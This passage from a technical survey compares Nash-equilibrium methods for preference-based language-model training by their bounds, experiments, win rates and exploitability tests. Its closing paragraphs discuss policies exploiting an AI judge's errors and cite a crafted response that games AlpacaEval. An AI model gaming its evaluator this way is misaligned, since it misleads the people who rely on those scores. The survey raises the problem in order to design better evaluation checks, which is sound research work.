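For a language model, the rarest answer is so improbable that the general bound is useless, but a bound for one rival μ is more informative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the preference model's error changes the win rate between μ and π̂ by at most ε√(C_μ C_π̂), where C_π = Σ_y π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x). Best-of-Nash with 64 samples makes no answer more than 64 times as likely as π_ref does, so C_π̂ is at most 64. If C_μ is also at most 64, the change is at most 64ε, which is below 1/2 only if ε is below about 0.008.

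The method did well in tests despite these weak guarantees. With 64 samples from a Llama 3 model, its win rate against the datasets' reference answers rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Each test used 100 prompts and a language model as the judge. However, a win rate against fixed answers does not measure exploitability. The method also cannot recover a good answer that π_ref almost never gives.

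### Another meaning of "restricted Nash equilibrium"

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses the term "restricted Nash equilibrium" for an equilibrium under a limit on what each player can see. The paper studies multi-step tasks in which people compare whole sequences of states and actions. To find a von Neumann winner, it gives each player a separate copy of the task and sets the payoff to the probability that people prefer that player's sequence.

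Wang and colleagues allow each player to condition only on its own past states and actions, whereas in an ordinary multi-step game each player would see both copies of the task and could react to the other's moves. The allowed policies are then exactly the history-dependent policies of the original task. An equilibrium under this restriction is therefore an equilibrium over the full policy space, and any policy in it is a von Neumann winner.

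The earlier two-token version of rock, paper, scissors shows why the limit is needed. Its equilibrium policy produces TT (rock), a mixed answer (paper) and HH (scissors) a third of the time each, with HT and TH equally likely. Suppose a rival could see the opponent's first token before writing its own second one. It could start with H, then write H if the opponent started with H and T otherwise. This rival never loses, and against the equilibrium policy it wins half the time and ties half the time, a win rate of 75% when a tie counts as half a win. But in the original problem, people compare finished answers that two models wrote separately, so neither model can react to the other.

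Wang and colleagues show that the players can learn independently if preferences depend only on the final state. Each player runs an algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes. After each comparison, one player receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. If each algorithm's regret over K episodes is at most b√K, then 16b²/ε² episodes are enough for a duality gap of ε. With b = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 160,000 episodes.

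A language model fits this description if the state is all the text written so far, because the final state then contains the whole answer. But this requires a separate state for every possible text, so regret bounds that grow with the number of states are useless.

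## What have experiments with neural policies shown?

Neural policies trained on preference games usually beat the models they started from by a wide margin. Several experiments suggest that training works better when the policy or its opponent is tied to an older policy. It is much less clear whether training reaches an equilibrium, because researchers can compute exploitability in small games but mostly report win rates against a few opponents for language models.

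### Small games where exploitability can be computed

With a hundred possible answers, the best-response formula gives a policy's exploitability directly. Tiapkin and colleagues trained a neural policy on a game of this size. Each prompt is a 2 × 2 matrix Θ_x of random numbers, and the preferences are

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(A_yy' − A_y'y), with A = U Θ_x Vᵀ,

where U and V are fixed random matrices with one row per answer. No Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences. The reference policy is uniform and β is 0.01. The policy is a small ReLU network that reads Θ_x and outputs a score for each answer. Tiapkin and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged the results over 25 random seeds.

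Nash Prox reached the lowest exploitability. EGPO's second half-step did not stabilise training. Online DPO, which applies DPO to fresh pairs of the policy's own answers, diverged. Every baseline's exploitability rose at times during training. Nash Prox also did better when its target policy was a moving average than when it was a copy of the current policy, renewed every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. Its convergence proof does not cover the moving average.

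Tiapkin and colleagues take the temporary rises in exploitability as a demonstration that guarantees for the final policy require a strong enough penalty. The rises are weaker evidence than that, because a policy can converge despite them. Several convergence proofs track the KL divergence from the equilibrium, which can fall while exploitability rises.

The same paper tests rock-paper-scissors with three adjustable scores, β = 0.01 and the reference policy (11/18, 1/3, 1/18). EGPO and Nash Prox were steadier than online IPO. EGPO did better early in training and Nash Prox did better later. Exploitability rose at times under all three methods.

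*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* tests a tabular policy in simulations with random preferences among ten answers. EGPO's duality gap fell geometrically, as the paper's theorem predicts. EGPO's advantage was largest at β = 0.01, while at larger β plain mirror descent was about as fast. Nash-MD's gap levelled off above zero, and its policy-gradient version converged only when β was large. The paper also plots runs with a neural policy and 100 answers, but draws no conclusions from them.

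These networks are less restricted than a language model. The neural policy in *EGPO* has only one prompt and separate output weights for each answer, so it can represent any policy with positive probabilities. The network of Tiapkin and colleagues has 128 hidden units for 100 answers, which is enough to represent any such distribution for a single prompt, but it is restricted in how the distribution can vary between prompts. The experiments therefore test whether gradient training works with shared parameters more than they test what happens when the equilibrium lies far outside the policy class.

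### Five experiments on language models

Two newer papers add experiments with language models. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against several of its own earlier versions at once. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implement Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), an iterative method based on the DPO loss. They ran their experiments in 2024, so the models are old by current standards.

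| Experiment | Starting model | Prompts | Training judge | Evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | fine-tuned summariser | TL;DR, posts to summarise | learned preference model | PaLM 2 Large |
| *EGPO* | Gemma 2, 2B | PKU-SafeRLHF, safety-related questions | another Gemma 2, 2B | the training judge |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4B | about 80,000 from RLHFlow | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 3, 27B |
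| Wu, Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9B | a new set in each of three rounds | ArmoRM, an 8B reward model | GPT-5-mini |
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

In all five, models stand in for people during both training and evaluation.

### Direct comparisons between trained models

In their summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues trained each model against a geometric mixture of its current policy and the reference policy. A weight of 0 on the reference policy gives pure self-play, and a weight of 1 gives a fixed opponent. The model trained with a weight of 0.125 beat the self-play model in 59% of comparisons and the model trained against the fixed opponent in 84%. The models trained with weights of 0.25 and 0.375 beat the self-play model in 50.4% and 54.5% of comparisons.

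The model with weight 0.125 also won 60% of comparisons against a model trained on a fitted reward. Munos and colleagues warn that this comparison may be unfair because the reward model and the preference model could differ in quality. They used the same settings for all the game-based methods and did not aim to show that one method is better.

EGPO did best in its own paper's experiment, with β = 0.1 and rank-256 adapters. Its best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD, 72.8% for mirror descent and 71.9% for MPO. In direct comparisons between each method's two best checkpoints, EGPO won 53–56% of the time against Nash-MD and 51–53% against MPO. Each figure comes from ten answers to each of 100 prompts. If the 1,000 comparisons were independent wins and losses, the 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points, so EGPO's head-to-head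 lead over MPO could be due to chance.

The policy-gradient version of Nash-MD beat the reference policy only 55.2% of the time. *EGPO* attributes the gap between the two versions of Nash-MD to its own implementation, which avoids an inner minimisation. But the better version also sampled its training answers at temperature 2, as described earlier, while the policy-gradient version sampled from all tokens at temperature 1. The paper's mirror descent and its standard online IPO, which reached only 66.8%, differ by the same change in sampling. Sampling may therefore explain some of the gap between the two versions of Nash-MD.

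Tiapkin and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for one pass over the prompts. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO (99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points). All three methods beat the starting model more than 93% of the time. Online DPO had diverged in the small game, but it won 52.8% of comparisons with online IPO, so its failure on strongly cyclic preferences did not predict its rank on a language model.

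The evaluation judge was given each pair of responses in both orders. Its choice changed with the order in about 40% of cases, which Tiapkin and colleagues excluded. If 40% of judgments were excluded for every pair of methods, counting them as ties would reduce Nash Prox's win rates to about 52.1% and 53.8%. The reversals also mean that the judge often lacks the symmetry the game requires.

### What the runs cost

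One Nash Prox run took about 11 hours on two A100 GPUs, with a third serving the preference model, or about 33 GPU-hours. The baselines took about as long. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the language-model comparison because they estimated that each would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. Nash-MD was slow because it has to sample from a geometric mixture of two models. EGPO was slow because the available code repeatedly moved the optimiser's data off the GPU and back. Better code could make EGPO much faster, so its estimate doesn't measure the algorithm itself.

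The exclusion matters because EGPO did best in its own language-model experiment and Nash Prox did best in another, but neither experiment compares the two. In the small game, by contrast, all 25 seeds of a configuration finished in under five minutes.

### Scores against fixed opponents

Other experiments measure how often a model's answers beat fixed reference answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 does this on 805 instructions, usually with a statistical correction for judges' preference for long answers. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts.

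In the experiment by Wu, Huang and colleagues, the starting model scored 50.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Their method raised this to 57.3%, compared with 56.1% for INPO, 56.0% for SPPO and 54.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 52.3%, compared with 48.0% for INPO and 45.0% for the starting model. Its 1.2-point lead over INPO on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions is within sampling error, but its lead on Arena-Hard is larger, at 4.3 points.

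Scores from different papers are not comparable. Tsai and colleagues quote an AlpacaEval score of 42.6% for INPO, compared with the 56.1% reported above, but that run started from a different model.

DNO samples several answers from the current model, and a stronger teacher model rates these and one reference answer. Training then applies the DPO loss to pairs with clearly different ratings. After three rounds, Llama's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o was 45.3%, up from 31.7%, and Mistral's was 18.4%, up from 6.8%. Average answer length also rose, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. The correction may not fully remove the effect of length.

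GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent in these runs, so some of the gain may reflect its bias towards answers like its own. When Llama 3.1 70B was the teacher instead, the smaller Llama model kept 62% of its gain against GPT-4o. The drop could come from less accurate ratings or from less bias towards GPT-4o's style of answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

Much of the improvement also seems to depend on details outside the preference game. Tsai and colleagues tested variants that removed the teacher's answers, stopped reusing pairs from earlier rounds, or kept only pairs in which the teacher's answer won. These scored 6 to 10 points below the full method. Varying the number of sampled answers from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points. Each configuration ran only once, so it is unknown how much scores vary randomly between runs.

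### Did cycles in preferences matter?

Nash learning has its clearest advantage over reward learning when preferences form cycles, but the newer experiments mostly use preferences without cycles. ArmoRM gives each answer a single score, and GPT-4o rates all the answers to a prompt on one scale, so the training preferences rank the answers to each prompt, apart from ties. These experiments can compare training methods, but they cannot show that learning from cyclic preferences helps.

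Cycles were possible in the other experiments, but the results between trained models were still nearly transitive. In *EGPO*, MPO beat Nash-MD directly, and both beat the reference policy, but MPO did so by a smaller margin. *EGPO* therefore describes its judge's preferences as non-transitive, although these results don't form a cycle. In Munos and colleagues' results, the reward-trained model beat self-play, self-play beat a model averaged over training, and that model beat the reward-trained one. Each won only about 51% of the time, and every cycle in the table has margins about this small.

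The models in these tables can be ranked without cycles, so the tables give little evidence that cycles affected the outcome. Individual answers could still form cycles, because a model's win rate averages over many answers.

### What a win-rate table can establish

Suppose a table compares π with several opponents. Without a KL penalty, its exploitability is at least

(highest win rate of any tested opponent against π) − 1/2.

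In the summarisation experiment, the model with weight 0.125 beat self-play 59% of the time, so self-play has an exploitability of at least 0.09 under the evaluation judge. The model with weight 0.125 beat every other model in the table, so the table gives no positive lower bound on its exploitability. The same is true of Nash Prox and EGPO in their own experiments. A table like this can show that a policy is not an equilibrium, but it can't show that a policy is one, because an untested opponent may still beat it badly.

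A score against fixed reference answers is even less informative. It does not compare the trained models with each other, and it could rise while a policy cycles as described earlier. Comparing every saved version of a policy with every other could detect such cycling.

Comparing policies in the KL-regularised game also requires correcting win rates for each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, EGPO's 53.1% win rate against one MPO checkpoint would be a tie in this game if EGPO's divergence were 0.31 higher than the checkpoint's. The win-rate tables do not include these divergences.

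The judge used for evaluation determines which game the win rates in the table measure. *EGPO* uses the same model as the judge for training, checkpoint selection and evaluation, so its win rates measure performance in the game the policies were trained to play. They don't show whether the policies learned to exploit that judge's errors. Tiapkin and colleagues evaluate with a larger model, which is a better check on answer quality, but a policy could be an equilibrium under the training judge and still lose under the evaluation judge.

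Differences in tuning make the comparisons harder to interpret. Tiapkin and colleagues chose settings by each model's win rate against the starting model, using the same judge as in the final evaluation. They searched over three learning rates and three values of β, plus three schedules for the target policy in Nash Prox, which allows up to 27 combinations for Nash Prox and nine for each baseline. The search selected β = 0.001 for Nash Prox and β = 0.01 for the others, so the final models were trained on different regularised games. A smaller β lets a policy move further from the reference to raise its win rate, although Nash Prox also penalises moving away from its recent policies.

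Tuning can change results more than the choice of algorithm does. In the experiments of Tsai and colleagues, two learning rates gave win rates 5 to 10 points apart. Their versions of SPPO and online DPO ended slightly below the starting model, but they draw no conclusions about those methods because they searched few settings. But in the experiment by Wu, Huang and colleagues, SPPO finished almost six points above its starting model on AlpacaEval.

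### Training a rival against the finished policy

A trained best-response test freezes the policy and trains a rival to beat it, which could reveal opponents that a win-rate table leaves out. None of the five language-model comparisons above included this test.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method for two-player, multi-step games. Alongside the main agent, a second network, the exploiter, learns to estimate the value of the agent's current policy against its best response. This estimate can be too high or too low. For a language model, measuring the win rate of an actual rival policy would be safer, because apart from sampling error it gives a lower bound on exploitability.

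A rival trained to beat a policy can fail because its own training went badly, so its failure is weak evidence that the policy is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues trained one model specifically to beat the fixed reference policy, and it succeeded 94.3% of the time. Every other trained model beat the reference policy more often, up to 99% of the time, though the KL penalty and the change of judge may explain part of this. Researchers could check the test by first training a rival against the starting model, which existing methods already beat easily.

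The test should also train rivals from several starting points, such as the reference policy, the frozen policy and models trained by other methods. Training a rival with the same network and adapter size tests for a restricted equilibrium, while training a larger one can reveal losses to policies outside the class. If each rival took as much compute as a Nash Prox run, testing three policies from three starting points would take about 300 GPU-hours, less than a third of the estimate for one EGPO configuration.

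Another rival takes less compute because it needs no training. It samples 64 answers from the frozen policy and returns the one that does best, according to the training judge, against other samples from that policy. If it won 70% of comparisons with fresh samples, the frozen policy's exploitability in the unregularised game would be at least 0.2. The rival may lie outside the policy class, so its success would not rule out a restricted equilibrium.

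Either kind of rival may win by fooling the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built a model that gives the same crafted response to every instruction and scores 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A policy that loses to such a response has a real weakness in the game defined by that judge, even though people would not prefer the response. Human judges or a second model would have to check a successful rival's answers to tell whether the policy or the judge had failed.
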